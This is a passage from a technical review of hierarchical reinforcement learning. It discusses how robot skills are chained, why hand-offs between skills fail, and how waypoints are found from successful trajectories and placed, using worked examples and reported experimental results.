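The results were similar for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and move it to a random place, to a fixed place, or to both places in one of two pairs, one after the other. DiRL took longer on the last task but eventually did about as well. The arm received exact positions instead of camera images, so the results are better evidence about how training scales than about how chained skills work on real robots.

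### The hand-off problem

Many robot systems train each skill separately and chain the skills afterwards, whereas DiRL trains them in sequence. Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, measured what can go wrong at the hand-off from one skill to the next. They used 13 skills that a simulated arm had learned by imitation, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. From familiar starting states, the skills succeeded 79% of the time on average.

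In the ten worst chains of three skills, the arm completed the first skill in 88.5% of attempts, the first two in 34.3% and all three in 7.6%. The second skill therefore succeeded in only 39% of the attempts in which the first had succeeded, and the third in 22% of the attempts in which the first two had. If each skill had succeeded 79% of the time after the previous one, the arm would have completed all three in 49% of attempts.

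To find the cause, Wagh and colleagues reset different parts of the scene to their usual state whenever the arm got stuck. This was a separate, smaller run, so the success rate without any reset differs slightly.

| What they reset | Success over three skills |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| The arm | 13.2% |
| The arm and the drawers | 21.2% |
| The arm and objects displaced by earlier skills | 26.8% |
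| Everything | 51.8% |

The position of the arm made little difference. The problem was mostly the state of the scene. For example, an earlier skill might leave a drawer open when the next skill had not been trained with it open. With everything reset, success rose to about the 49% predicted by multiplying the skills' individual success rates. These chains are extreme cases. Over all 20 chains that Wagh and colleagues tested, the success rate was 28.6%, or 60.0% with a full reset.

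Trying again doesn't help if the scene stays the same. All eight attempts at a skill failed from the hand-off states, although at least one of eight succeeded from familiar starting states. *Long-VLA* (2025) reports a similar loss in vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The same skills did worse in sequence than when started independently.

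Besides being unfamiliar, some hand-off states make the next subtask physically harder. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes an attempt in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer, but the open drawer then blocked its access to the bowl. The model's choice of subtasks was sensible but did not account for how the first would affect the second.

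DiRL trains the second policy from the states where the first policy ends. This helps when those states are unfamiliar, but does little when they are bad places to start. If the waypoint region includes the dead-end room and 30% of arrivals end up there, the second policy can succeed at most 70% of the time, however long it trains. Raising that limit would require changing the first policy, but it gets its full reward for arriving anywhere in the region, and DiRL doesn't go back to retrain it.

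### Building the chain backward

One way to avoid bad hand-offs is to learn the skills backward from the goal. *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (Konidaris and Barto, 2009) introduced a method in which the agent first learns a skill for reaching the goal from nearby. It also learns, from the skill's successes and failures, a classifier that predicts which states the skill works from. The agent then learns a second skill for reaching those states, a third for reaching the states where the second works, and so on until the chain reaches the start of the task.

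Each skill is thus trained to reach states from which the next skill has worked. In the nine-room building, an accurate start set would leave out the dead-end room, since every attempt from there fails. Nobody has to specify the waypoint regions in advance, because they follow from what the agent can already do.

Konidaris and Barto tested the method on a task in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles into a hole. Across 100 runs, agents that built skill chains were clearly ahead of agents without skills after 50 attempts, and they eventually found better solutions. Agents given the finished skills from the start did well immediately, which suggests that the skills themselves caused the improvement. However, the agent must reach the goal at least once before it can build the first skill, so backward chaining cannot start on a task that the agent never completes.

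### Making each skill finish in a good state

Another approach is to train the skills separately and then fine-tune each one on the states in which the previous skill ends. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, argue that this gets harder as the chain gets longer. A robot that learns to attach a chair leg on a messy table may leave the table even messier. The next skill then has to handle a wider range of starting states, and it leaves an even wider range for the skill after it.

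Their method, T-STAR, also trains each skill to finish in a state that suits the next one. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to give values near 1 to states from which the next skill has succeeded and values near 0 to the states in which the current skill tends to end. The reward for skill $i$ is then

$$R^i = \lambda_1 R^i_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 R^i_{\text{demo}} + \lambda_3 D^{i+1}(s)$$

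The first term rewards progress on the subtask, and the second rewards behaviour that resembles demonstrations. The third, called terminal-state regularisation, applies only when the skill finishes successfully in state $s$. The weights $\lambda$ balance the three terms. The method repeatedly fine-tunes each skill in turn and updates the discriminators as the skills change.

Lee and colleagues tested T-STAR on two simulated furniture-assembly tasks with four subtasks each. Policies trained with ordinary fine-tuning assembled the table in 59% of attempts and the chair in none. With the same amount of training, T-STAR policies assembled the table in 87% of attempts and the chair in 56%. The ordinary policies learned the first three steps of the chair but not the last, which fits the argument that the problem grows along the chain. Both methods used 200 demonstrations for each part, and the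 arm returned to its initial position after every step, which removed one source of bad hand-offs.

T-STAR prepares each skill for one particular successor. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, considered skills that have to work in any order, such as driving a small racing car through straights, left turns and right turns. A car that only learns to reach the end of a segment may get there facing a wall. They therefore give each policy, when it finishes, the value of continuing with whichever next subtask would go worst from that state:

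$$\min_{\sigma'} V(s, \sigma')$$

Here $\sigma'$ ranges over the possible next subtasks. The car learns to leave each segment pointing straight ahead, because that is a reasonable start for any next subtask.

### Repairing the scene during a run

Another approach leaves the skills as they are and corrects the hand-off while the robot is working. Wagh and colleagues trained a network to detect when a skill has stopped making progress, and another policy to put the drawers back. Together with some extra training of the skills, this raised the success rate on their ten worst chains from 7.6% to 26.5%. The same number of retries without any repair gave a success rate of 12.9%.

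Fine-tuning the skills on about 6,000 demonstrations that began in hand-off states gave only 11.7%. These skills were trained by imitation, so reinforcement learning from the same states might still do better.

Repairs can also do harm. Closing the drawer undoes useful work if the next skill needs it open, and success on one chain fell from 32% to 21%. On a real arm, the system rescued 3 of 21 failing attempts, compared with 0 of 19 without repair. Its detection of failures was not clearly better than chance.

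*LiLo-VLA* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids many of these problems by giving every skill similar starting conditions. Before each skill, a conventional motion planner moves the gripper to a set position near the object. The skill then relies on images from a wrist camera, in which the system blacks out irrelevant objects. If the robot fails to pick up an object, it returns to the set position and tries again, and if it fails to place one, it goes back to the pick-up step.

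In 21 simulated tasks, the system succeeded 69% of the time. On chains of 9 to 16 skills it succeeded 44% of the time, while $\pi_{0.5}$, a leading vision-language-action model, completed none. When the skills came in the order that $\pi_{0.5}$ had seen in training, however, $\pi_{0.5}$ did about as well as the system on the shorter tasks (83%, compared with 78%). Its success rate fell to zero when the order changed. In this experiment, then, separate skills helped mainly because the robot could recombine them.

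Without the recovery steps, success over all 21 tasks fell from 69% to 8%, partly because the success rates of consecutive skills multiply. If a skill succeeds 95% of the time, allowing a second, independent attempt raises its success rate to 99.75%, and the success rate of ten such skills in a row from 60% to 98%. This only works if the second attempt starts from a state the skill can handle, and the motion planner is meant to bring the robot to such a state.

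On a real arm, the system averaged 85% over eight tasks of four to eight skills, with five attempts at each. It completed every attempt at the three standard tasks and three of five attempts at a task with eight skills in a new order. A person checked whether each skill had succeeded, so the robot did not have to detect its own failures. The simulated version had similar help, since it received the exact positions of all objects.

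### Chained skills and single policies

Robots have also improved at long tasks in general. The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests them on simulated household activities. *Openpi Comet* (2025) reported completing 22 of 50 activities. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the 2026 edition, which has 100 activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and provides 200 human demonstrations of each. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports full success in 45.4% of 1,000 attempts for a complete system, 40.6% for several models and 27.2% for a single model. Because the challenge provides demonstrations, these scores are weak evidence of whether reinforcement learning works better on separate subtasks.

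Nouri and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly, without demonstrations. Their simulated arm learned to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it, with each skill practising from the states where the previous one ended. In the full chain, the three skills succeeded 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5% of the time, which multiplies to about 86%. Each rate was within three percentage points of the skill's success on its own, so the hand-offs had little effect on success.

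A single policy for the whole task succeeded slightly more often than the chain on average, at 91%. But it needed about 292,000 training steps, compared with 195,000 for the three skills together. One of its 15 training runs also failed completely, while the worst chain succeeded 67% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the chain used different rewards and a scripted movement to close the gripper.

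The separate skills were also reusable. Nouri and colleagues left all three unchanged and trained a fourth for placing the cube. With these four skills, the arm stacked one cube on another in 72% of attempts.

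## Choosing waypoints from successful trajectories

DiRL can train a chain of policies once someone has supplied the waypoints. If the agent has completed the task a few times, or a person has demonstrated it, a program can compute the waypoints from those successful trajectories instead.

### States that successes share and failures lack

A good candidate for a waypoint is a state that the agent passes through whenever it succeeds and misses when it fails. McGovern and Barto turned this idea into a score in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density* (2001). Their companion paper, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals* (2001), shows why counting visits isn't enough. An agent learning to walk from one room to another spent most of its time inside the rooms, so total visits did not single out the doorway. Counting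 each state at most once per attempt made the doorway stand out, but the counts were noisy and ignored failed attempts.

Diverse density uses the failures too. Let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that attempt $i$ passed through state $s$. The score is

$$DD(s) = \prod_{i \,\in\, \text{successes}} q_i(s) \prod_{i \,\in\, \text{failures}} \bigl(1 - q_i(s)\bigr)$$

McGovern and Barto compute $q_i$ from the distance between $s$ and every state on the trajectory, so a near miss also counts to some extent:

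$$q_i(s) = 1 - \prod_j \bigl(1 - p(s_{ij}, s)\bigr)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the $j$-th state of attempt $i$, and $p$ is a bell curve that peaks when the two states coincide.

Suppose the agent in the nine-room building has made five attempts. Two succeeded through the centre room and one through the west room. One failed in the dead-end room after entering it from the centre, and one ran out of time in the south-east room. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $q$ be 0.9 for a room that the attempt passed through and 0.1 for any other room.

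| Room | Successes through it (of 3) | Failures through it (of 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Goal room | 3 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Start room | 3 | 2 | 0.0073 |
| Centre | 2 | 1 | 0.0073 |
| West | 1 | 0 | 0.0073 |
| South | 2 | 2 | 0.0008 |
| East (dead end) | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The north room correctly gets the top score because both routes go through it. The goal room scores just as well because every successful trajectory ends there, so McGovern and Barto exclude the states around the start and the goal from the search.

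After only a few attempts, the highest score may be due to chance, so the method also requires a state to keep scoring highest over repeated attempts. After each attempt, the program recalculates the scores and updates a running average for every state at a peak, $\bar{c} \leftarrow \lambda(\bar{c} + 1)$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the average for a state that peaks every time rises from 0.9 to 1.71 to 2.44 and approaches 9. Once a state's average passes a threshold, the agent creates an option for reaching that state. The agent can begin the option in any state from which it reached the waypoint within $n$ steps on an earlier attempt. It learns the option's policy from its saved trajectories, with a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the waypoint.

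Multiplication makes the score sensitive to single attempts. UT Austin's lecture slides *Automatically Learning Useful Subgoals/Options* point out that one appearance in a failed attempt is enough to rule a state out. If $q$ is exactly 1 for a visited state, a single attempt that reached the north room and then ran out of time reduces that room's score from its maximum to zero. The slides also raise the question of what happens when there are several valid routes. By the same arithmetic, a success along one route rules out every state that lies only on other routes, so the rule can find places that all the routes share but can't propose one waypoint per route.

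Klissarov and colleagues add that the agent has to solve the task several times before the search can begin, and that most methods for finding bottlenecks struggle in large continuous state spaces. They also describe a variant by Stolle and Precup (2002) that doesn't require labeling attempts as successes or failures. The agent solves many different tasks in the same environment, and the states it keeps passing through become the waypoints.

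### Cutting demonstrations into ordered stages

Paul, van Baar and Roy-Chowdhury (2019), in *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery*, use no failed attempts at all. They assume that successful trajectories go through the same stages in the same order, and they train a neural network to recognise the stage from the state. The user chooses the number of stages. The procedure is as follows:

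1. Cut each trajectory into equal lengths and number them. With four stages, the first ten states of a 40-step trajectory get the label 1, the next ten the label 2, and so on.
2. Train the network to predict the label from the state alone.
3. Relabel each trajectory to fit the network's predictions as closely as possible, on condition that the labels never go down. An alignment method called dynamic time warping finds the best fit.
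4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until hardly any labels change.

Suppose one of the trajectories in the nine-room building takes 60 timesteps because the agent wandered around the start room for the first 30. Step 1 labels timesteps 16 to 30 as 2, although the agent hasn't left the room. In the other trajectories, the start room is mostly labeled 1, so the network predicts 1 for those timesteps too, and step 3 moves the boundary later.

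The method divides the whole state space into numbered stages and uses the boundaries between them as waypoints. The agent then trains with an extra reward for moving up a stage and a penalty for falling back.

Paul and colleagues tested this on three tasks with sparse rewards. In one, the agent tilted a board to roll a ball from the outer ring of a maze to the centre. In the other two, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a target, once in the open and once through a U-shaped maze. Each task came with 250 to 400 recorded trajectories. All the methods they compared started by imitating these recordings, but only the one with stages learned all three tasks. A reward based on estimated values did about as well as the staged method when the robot walked in the open, but failed on the other two tasks. The results come from three runs per method.

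In the ball maze, four stages lined up with the maze's bottlenecks. The walking tasks have no bottlenecks, and their stages divided the path roughly equally. The number of stages hardly mattered on the two easier tasks, but in the U-shaped maze the robot learned much faster with ten or more stages than with five.

The method depends on successful trajectories going through the stages in the same order. If an agent can place three cubes in any order, the network gets conflicting labels for the same kind of state. Paul and colleagues found that such deviations make the stages coarser, so the method gets gradually worse instead of failing outright.

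### Conditions that every demonstration meets

For tasks with many objects, it is often more useful to define a waypoint by what must be true than by where the agent must be. In *Learning Problem Decomposition for Efficient Sequential Multi-object Manipulation Planning*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) start from 40 unlabeled successful demonstrations with different initial layouts. They describe each moment by a list of true statements, such as "block B is on block C" or "nothing is on block B". PrefixSpan, a standard data-mining algorithm, then finds the groups of statements that come true in the same order in at least 90% of the demonstrations. The program drops every sequence that is part of a longer one, and the remaining sequences form the list of waypoints.

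If the goal is to stack A on B on C, then whatever the initial layout, C must first stand on a surface with nothing on C, then B must be on C with nothing on B, and then A can go on B. Other blocks don't appear in these waypoints because their positions varied between demonstrations. If the goal is two separate stacks, the order between the stacks doesn't matter, and the method returns more than one sequence.

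Zhang and colleagues used the waypoints to speed up a planner, a program that already knows what each action does and searches for a sequence that works. In one test, someone disturbs the blocks while the robot is building an eight-block tower, and the planner has to find a new way to finish. Without waypoints, it never found one within three minutes. With waypoints and a network to pick the nearest one, it took 4.3 seconds, or 2.4 seconds if it also ignored irrelevant blocks. This is evidence that the waypoints shorten a search, but only indirect evidence that they would make a subtask easier to learn, because no policy had to learn anything.

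This method treats a condition as must-pass if at least 36 of 40 demonstrations met it, so as many as four successful demonstrations may have done without it. Even a condition that every demonstration met may be a shared habit that the task doesn't require. In a simulated kitchen, the goal didn't specify whether to cook the tomato or the chicken first, but the demonstrations always began with the tomato, so the method required that order. Zhang and colleagues wanted this because the demonstrations followed a recipe, but an accidental habit would have had the same effect.

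The waypoints also don't specify the rest of the scene. On its way to "the tomato is cooked", the planner could cook the meat before the tomato. It would then reach the waypoint but could no longer follow the recipe. Zhang and colleagues never saw this happen and expect planners to avoid such detours because they take longer, but the researchers can't rule it out. Their method therefore loses the original planner's guarantee of eventually finding a solution if one exists.

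### Jumps in a learned reward

In *GORDON*, Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) use videos without recorded actions. They collected 25 demonstrations of each task by steering a simulated robot arm. Their program converts each frame into a graph of the objects and the distances between them. It leaves out the robot because the robot's constant movement would otherwise dominate. A neural network learns to map each graph to a point so that graphs from the same stage of different demonstrations are close together. The reward for a scene is minus the distance between its point and the average final point of the demonstrations.

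On a long task, this reward rises in steps. In a task where the robot puts shoes in a box, for example, the reward rises when the box opens and again when each shoe goes in. The program places a boundary at each large jump, so nobody has to choose the number of subtasks. It then trains a separate reward and policy for each segment.

The table gives success rates in per cent on four long tasks, averaged over five training runs.

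| Task | Hand-written reward for the whole task | Hand-made subtasks and rewards | GORDON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 0 | 62.5 | 95.0 |
| Put shoes in a box | 0 | 68.7 | 81.5 |
| Take shoes out of a box | 0 | 41.2 | 56.2 |
| Empty a container | 0 | 23.8 | 64.8 |
| Average | 0 | 49.0 | 74.4 |

The rise from 0 to 49% is good evidence for splitting these tasks, because both columns use hand-written rewards with access to the simulator's internal state. The further rise to 74.4% more likely comes from the rewards within the subtasks than from computed boundaries being better than hand-made ones. In the three tasks for which Protopapa and colleagues plot the reward, the computed boundaries almost coincide with the simulator's markers for the end of each subtask. When they removed a bonus that a second network gives for completing a subtask, success at putting shoes in a box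 fell from 81.5% to zero.

The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for taking shoes out of the box. The simulator supplied the positions of the objects, and a motion planner moved the arm back into place between subtasks. Because the reward doesn't account for the robot, a stage in which only the robot moves, such as walking through a door, would presumably produce no jump.

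### AutoSpec's four repairs

The methods above analyse the whole task before they split it. AutoSpec, the program of Ambadkar and colleagues, changes a task only where learning has gone wrong. It works together with a training method such as DiRL, which first learns policies for the edges of the abstract graph. AutoSpec then goes through the edges one by one. It leaves an edge alone if the policy already succeeds often enough, and also if there is no policy for it yet. For any other edge, it runs the policy to collect trajectories and tries four changes in a fixed order, from the smallest to the largest:

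1. **SeqRefine** trims the target region and the safe set. It keeps only the part of the target inside the *convex hull* of the target states that the agent has reached. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins. From the safe set, it removes the convex hull of the last few states before each violation.
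2. **AddRefine** inserts a waypoint in the middle of the edge.
3. **PastRefine** trims the region where the edge begins. It looks for a straight boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more) with the successful starting states on one side and the failed ones on the other, and keeps the successful side. Edges that led to the old region get a counterpart that leads to the trimmed one.
4. **OrRefine** looks for a detour through another region that already has an edge to the target.

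After each change, AutoSpec retrains the edge. It keeps the first change that raises the success probability above the threshold, and the training method then updates the policies for the new graph. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfying the changed graph also satisfies the original one.

AddRefine is the repair that creates a new waypoint. For an edge $e$ from region $u$ to region $u'$, it does the following:

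1. Start with an empty set of points.
2. Go through the sampled trajectories. If a trajectory reached $u'$ without leaving the safe set, add its middle state to the set. For a trajectory with $n$ entries, this is the entry at position $n/2$, rounded down.
3. Compute the convex hull of the collected points.
4. Keep only the part of the hull that lies in the safe set of $e$. This is the waypoint region $u''$.
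5. Create two edges, $u \to u''$ and $u'' \to u'$, each with the same safe set as $e$.
6. Replace $e$ with the two new edges.

If $\beta(e)$ is the safe set and $\zeta_i$ is the $i$-th trajectory, the waypoint region is

$$\beta(u'') = \beta(e) \cap \text{ConvexHull}\bigl\{\zeta_i[\lfloor |\zeta_i|/2 \rfloor] : \zeta_i \text{ satisfies } e\bigr\}$$

The method takes little computation and requires no information about walls or doors. It finds the midpoint in time, which may not divide the task evenly by difficulty. Unlike diverse density, it does not use the failed trajectories.

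### How well the repairs worked

Ambadkar and colleagues first tested each repair on a nine-room map they designed to require that repair. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Repair | What was wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine (target) | The target included a blocked room | 15 | 85 |
| SeqRefine (safe set) | The shortest route used a narrow, dangerous passage | 30 | 75 |
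| AddRefine | The route was too long for one policy | 20 | 90 |
| PastRefine | The goal was out of reach from some starting states | 40 | 80 |

OrRefine made success possible on a fifth map, where the direct route was blocked and the original policy had never succeeded. Each experiment consisted of five training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The improvements are large, but each map contained exactly the fault that the repair addresses, so the tests give little evidence of how often such faults occur.

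They are also hard to reconcile with the rule for accepting a change. Ambadkar and colleagues set the threshold at 99% so that even small improvements would show. If AutoSpec had applied that rule literally, it would have rejected every repair in the table, since none reached 99%. The experiments presumably used a looser test.

In a harder task, set in a building of 100 rooms, the agent had to go from the start through one of two regions, then a third region, then one of two more, and finally to the goal. DiRL alone almost never succeeded, but with AutoSpec it succeeded about 60% of the time. Ambadkar and colleagues name SeqRefine, PastRefine and OrRefine as the repairs for this result, so it is little evidence about waypoints in the middle of an edge.

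A further test, with random buildings, did use AddRefine. Each of the five seeds had its own arrangement of 100 rooms, with a 50% chance of a door between neighbouring rooms and the regions placed at random. In the main text, Ambadkar and colleagues report a final success rate of about 60%, compared with 20% for DiRL alone, and say that the repairs raised the success rate on the most difficult edges from below 20% to above 90%. In the appendix, they give a final rate of about 50% and say that the most common problem edge rose from 10–15% to 50–70% after AddRefine or SeqRefine. Both accounts show a clear improvement, but the gains on individual edges are much smaller in the appendix.

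AutoSpec took about 60% longer than DiRL, but its success rate was two or three times as high. DiRL took about 240 seconds to train the eight original edges. AutoSpec took 390 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 42, because it had to train four to seven more edges.

AutoSpec did not help on the original 100-room task when used with LSTS, another training method. DiRL concentrates on one edge before moving to the next, whereas LSTS spreads its practice over all the edges at once. With LSTS, the agent never reached three of the regions, including the goal, from the region before them, so AutoSpec had no successful trajectories to compute from on those edges. AutoSpec's usefulness therefore depends on how the underlying method explores.

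Ambadkar and colleagues also tried AutoSpec on a simulated robot arm that had to get around an invisible wall. SeqRefine removed the part of the intermediate region that the arm could not reach, and PastRefine kept the positions from which the arm could go on to the target. Both refinements helped. The researchers did not use AddRefine on the arm, so the evidence for its midpoints comes only from agents that move around rooms.

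Midpoints may be harder to use on a robot with many joints, because a convex hull has no volume unless it is built from more points than the state has dimensions. On a floor plan, two midpoints give a line segment, which an agent will rarely hit exactly, and three can give a triangle. For a robot arm whose state has 25 numbers, AddRefine would need at least 26 successful trajectories to produce a region with any volume.

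### When the hull covers a dead end

A convex hull contains everything between its points, including places no successful trajectory visited. For example, suppose an agent starts at (0, 5) on a map and its goal is far to the east. A room between them covers $x$ from 3 to 7 and $y$ from 4 to 6. The agent can enter the room through a one-way door in the west wall but can't leave. Successful trajectories go around the room, some to the north and some to the south, and four of them have the midpoints (4, 8), (6, 8), (4, 2) and (6, 2).

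The hull of these points is the rectangle with $x$ from 4 to 6 and $y$ from 2 to 8, which has an area of 2 × 6 = 12. The part inside the dead-end room has $x$ from 4 to 6 and $y$ from 4 to 6, an area of 2 × 2 = 4. So one third of the waypoint region is in the dead-end room, even though all four midpoints were good places to be. Intersecting the region with the safe set doesn't remove this part, because no rule forbids entering the room.

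In practice, far more than a third of the arrivals may end in the trap. The agent can reach the waypoint region at (4, 5) in four steps through the one-way door. The nearest points of the region outside the room, (4, 7) and (4, 3), are at least six steps away. With discounting, a policy trained only to reach the waypoint therefore gets a higher return by entering the trap. As the policy improves at the first subtask, the agent can complete the second less often.

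AutoSpec may detect the problem when it trains the two new edges, since the second will have a low success rate. It would then reject the waypoint and lose the benefit of the split. If it keeps the waypoint, PastRefine can repair the region when it processes the edge from the waypoint to the goal. PastRefine compares the states from which the agent reached the goal with those from which it didn't, and finds failures between $y = 4$ and $y = 6$ and successes on either side.

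No single straight line can separate the failures from both groups of successes. The best option is to cut along one wall of the room. For example, a line at $y = 6$ keeps the part from $y = 6$ to $y = 8$ and excludes the trap, but it also excludes the southern route, which was just as good. The first policy then has to learn to reach this smaller region, so it no longer earns a reward for walking into the trap.

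PastRefine also needs some successful starting states to separate from the failed ones. If the first policy has already learned to enter the trap every time, the second subtask never succeeds and there are no such states.

A simpler precaution would be to group nearby midpoints before computing hulls. The northern and southern midpoints would then form two regions, which the graph could include as alternatives. Each group has only two midpoints, so its hull would be a line segment, and the program would need more successes or a small margin around the points. A hull around one group can still cover an obstacle or a trap, but it covers much less unexplored ground.

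### Early and lucky successes

All of these methods learn from the agent's successes, and its early successes are a biased sample of the ways to do a task. They come mostly from routes that a poor policy can follow and from starting positions close to the goal. For example, a short route through a narrow door may be best for a trained agent but missing from the early data. The waypoints will then steer practice towards a longer route with wider doors.

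Successful trajectories can also mislead because some succeed by luck. Suppose an agent tries a dangerous passage 100 times and gets through on 10 of them, and tries a safe detour 5 times and succeeds on 4. The passage then accounts for 10 of the 14 successful trajectories, or 71%. A method that uses only successes will favour the passage, although it works 10% of the time and the detour works 80% of the time. A waypoint's value depends on how often the agent succeeds after going there, which can't be calculated from successful trajectories alone.

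Diverse density corrects for this because the 90 failures in the passage count against the passage. AutoSpec also has some protection, since it tries to cut dangerous areas out of the safe set before it adds a waypoint. But it can recognise those areas only from trajectories that broke a constraint. An agent that gets stuck in a dead end or runs out of time leaves no violation for AutoSpec to find.

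Expert demonstrations rely little on luck, but they can cover too few states. Paul and colleagues recorded trajectories in the ball maze from a well-trained policy and from a planner that looked only a short way ahead. The well-trained policy rarely visited some states, so the network had little basis for assigning them to a stage, and an agent trained with these stages got trapped in the outermost ring. The planner's trajectories were less efficient but covered much more of the maze, and an agent trained with stages learned from them did not get trapped.

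Paul and colleagues solved this with another network that measures how much a state resembles the recorded ones. If the resemblance is too low, the state counts as stage zero, whatever the stage classifier predicts. With this correction, the agent also learned reliably from the expert's recordings, with a better learning curve than it had with the planner's.

More successes make it easier to tell a real bottleneck from a coincidence, so McGovern and Barto wait for a state to keep its high score over many attempts. But successes are scarce on the tasks that need waypoints most. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 500 attempts to collect five successful trajectories, and it has a 37% chance of getting none in its first 100.

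## How the position, number and size of waypoints affect learning

AutoSpec puts its waypoints halfway along successful trajectories, counted in steps. In the 20-step combination lock, halfway is the best possible place, because every step is equally hard. If the agent guesses and can start practising at the waypoint, a waypoint after step $h$ costs it on average

$$2^h + 2^{20-h}$$

attempts.

| Waypoint after step | First piece | Second piece | Total |
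|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 256 | 4,352 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 32 | 32,800 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 2 | 524,290 |

When the waypoint is not near the middle, the harder piece takes nearly all the attempts. Moving the waypoint two steps from the middle roughly doubles the total number of attempts, and moving it five steps multiplies the total by 16. Even a waypoint one step before the end halves the number of attempts compared with the undivided task.

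### Splitting by difficulty

A common rule for placing a waypoint therefore looks only at the harder of the two pieces. If $d$ measures how hard it is to get from one state to another, the best waypoint $w$ between a start $s$ and a goal $g$ is the one that minimises

$$\max\{d(s,w),\, d(w,g)\}$$

The scale of $d$ doesn't matter as long as $d$ ranks stretches correctly from easy to hard. In the lock, counting steps and counting expected attempts both put the waypoint after step 10. Counting steps gives the wrong ranking when a short stretch is harder than a long one.

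Suppose the first 15 steps of a 20-step route cross an open floor, where 80% of random actions are good enough, and the last five go through a narrow doorway, where only 10% are. As in the lock, a mistake ends the attempt. A waypoint after step 10 leaves the whole doorway in the second piece, and the agent needs about 305,000 attempts. A waypoint after step 17, two steps into the doorway, reduces this to about 3,800. The pieces are then 17 and 3 steps long, but they are much closer in difficulty than with the earlier waypoint.

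Straight-line distance is an even worse measure because it ignores walls. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the "shortest transition distance", the average number of steps the fastest possible policy needs to get from one state to another. By this measure, the dead-end room in the nine-room building is infinitely far from the goal. But it still counts time, so it would not account for the narrow doorway if a skilled agent can walk through at normal speed.

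The most direct measure of difficulty is how often a policy succeeds after a fixed amount of practice. DiRL bases its edge costs on success rates, but these are only available after training, when the waypoints are already in place. Most methods therefore use estimated distance in steps as an approximate measure of difficulty.

### How far ahead a waypoint should be

Many agents choose a new waypoint as they go, always about $k$ steps ahead. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, analysed the choice of $k$ for an agent on a straight line that has to decide whether to go left or right. Its estimate of the distance to any target contains a random error proportional to that distance. The agent can make two mistakes. It can choose a waypoint in the wrong direction, or it can choose the right waypoint and then step away from it. If the goal is $T$ steps away and $\sigma$ is the relative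 size of the errors, the probability of a wrong step is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{(T/k)^2+1}}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{k^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula to a goal 100 steps away and errors of 10%. Without a waypoint, the agent would go the wrong way 44% of the time.

| Steps to the waypoint | Wrong waypoint | Wrong step towards it | Upper limit on errors |
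|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | under 0.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 24% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 29% | 29% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 39% | 39% |

Waypoints two steps to the left and two steps to the right are almost equally far from the goal, so errors in the value estimates make it hard to tell which is closer. A waypoint 50 steps away is easy to choose but nearly as hard to head for as the goal itself. The best spacing in this model is the square root of the distance to the goal. The model assumes that the errors for neighbouring states are independent, which Park and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for a smooth neural network.

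Their experiments show a similar pattern. Of waypoints 1, 5, 15, 25, 50 and 100 steps ahead, those 25 to 50 steps ahead generally worked best, and very close ones did badly. They also compared HIQL with an earlier method that uses the very next state as the waypoint. In a large maze, a simulated four-legged robot succeeded 49% of the time with that method and 51% with no waypoints. It succeeded 87% of the time with the version of HIQL that predicts its more distant waypoints directly as states.

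Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, found a similar range for a method that uses intermediate states only during training. The method cancels the usual penalty of 1 per step when the state $k$ steps later is closer to the goal. Of the $k$ values tested (15, 25, 35 and 45), the middle ones generally worked best, though the best value varied with the recordings.

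The choice of states mattered far more than the spacing. Averaged over three tasks, the success score was 38.8 both without the extra reward and when Zhang gave it at random moments. It was 41.9 when every step with a state $k$ steps later earned the reward, and 72.6 when only those with clear progress did. In one of the mazes, success was lower when every such step earned the reward (46%) than when none did (53%).

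A waypoint can also be too far away for the agent to reach in the time allowed. HRAC, the method of Zhang, Guo and colleagues, penalises waypoints more than $k$ steps away. They proved that the agent can still act optimally under this restriction in a deterministic task, because an agent following a shortest path to a distant waypoint would take the same first $k$ actions if its target were the state $k$ steps along that path. The proof assumes that the low-level policy is perfect and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover buildings with dead ends the agent can't leave. In four of five simulated tasks, HRAC learned faster and performed better in the end than the methods without the restriction, and it matched the best of them in the fifth.

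### How many waypoints

When split into equal pieces, the 20-step lock takes 2,048 attempts with two pieces, 128 with four and 40 with ten. Twenty pieces also take 40, so the last ten waypoints don't reduce the number of attempts. Most of the benefit comes from the first few waypoints, but every waypoint adds another hand-off where the chain can fail.

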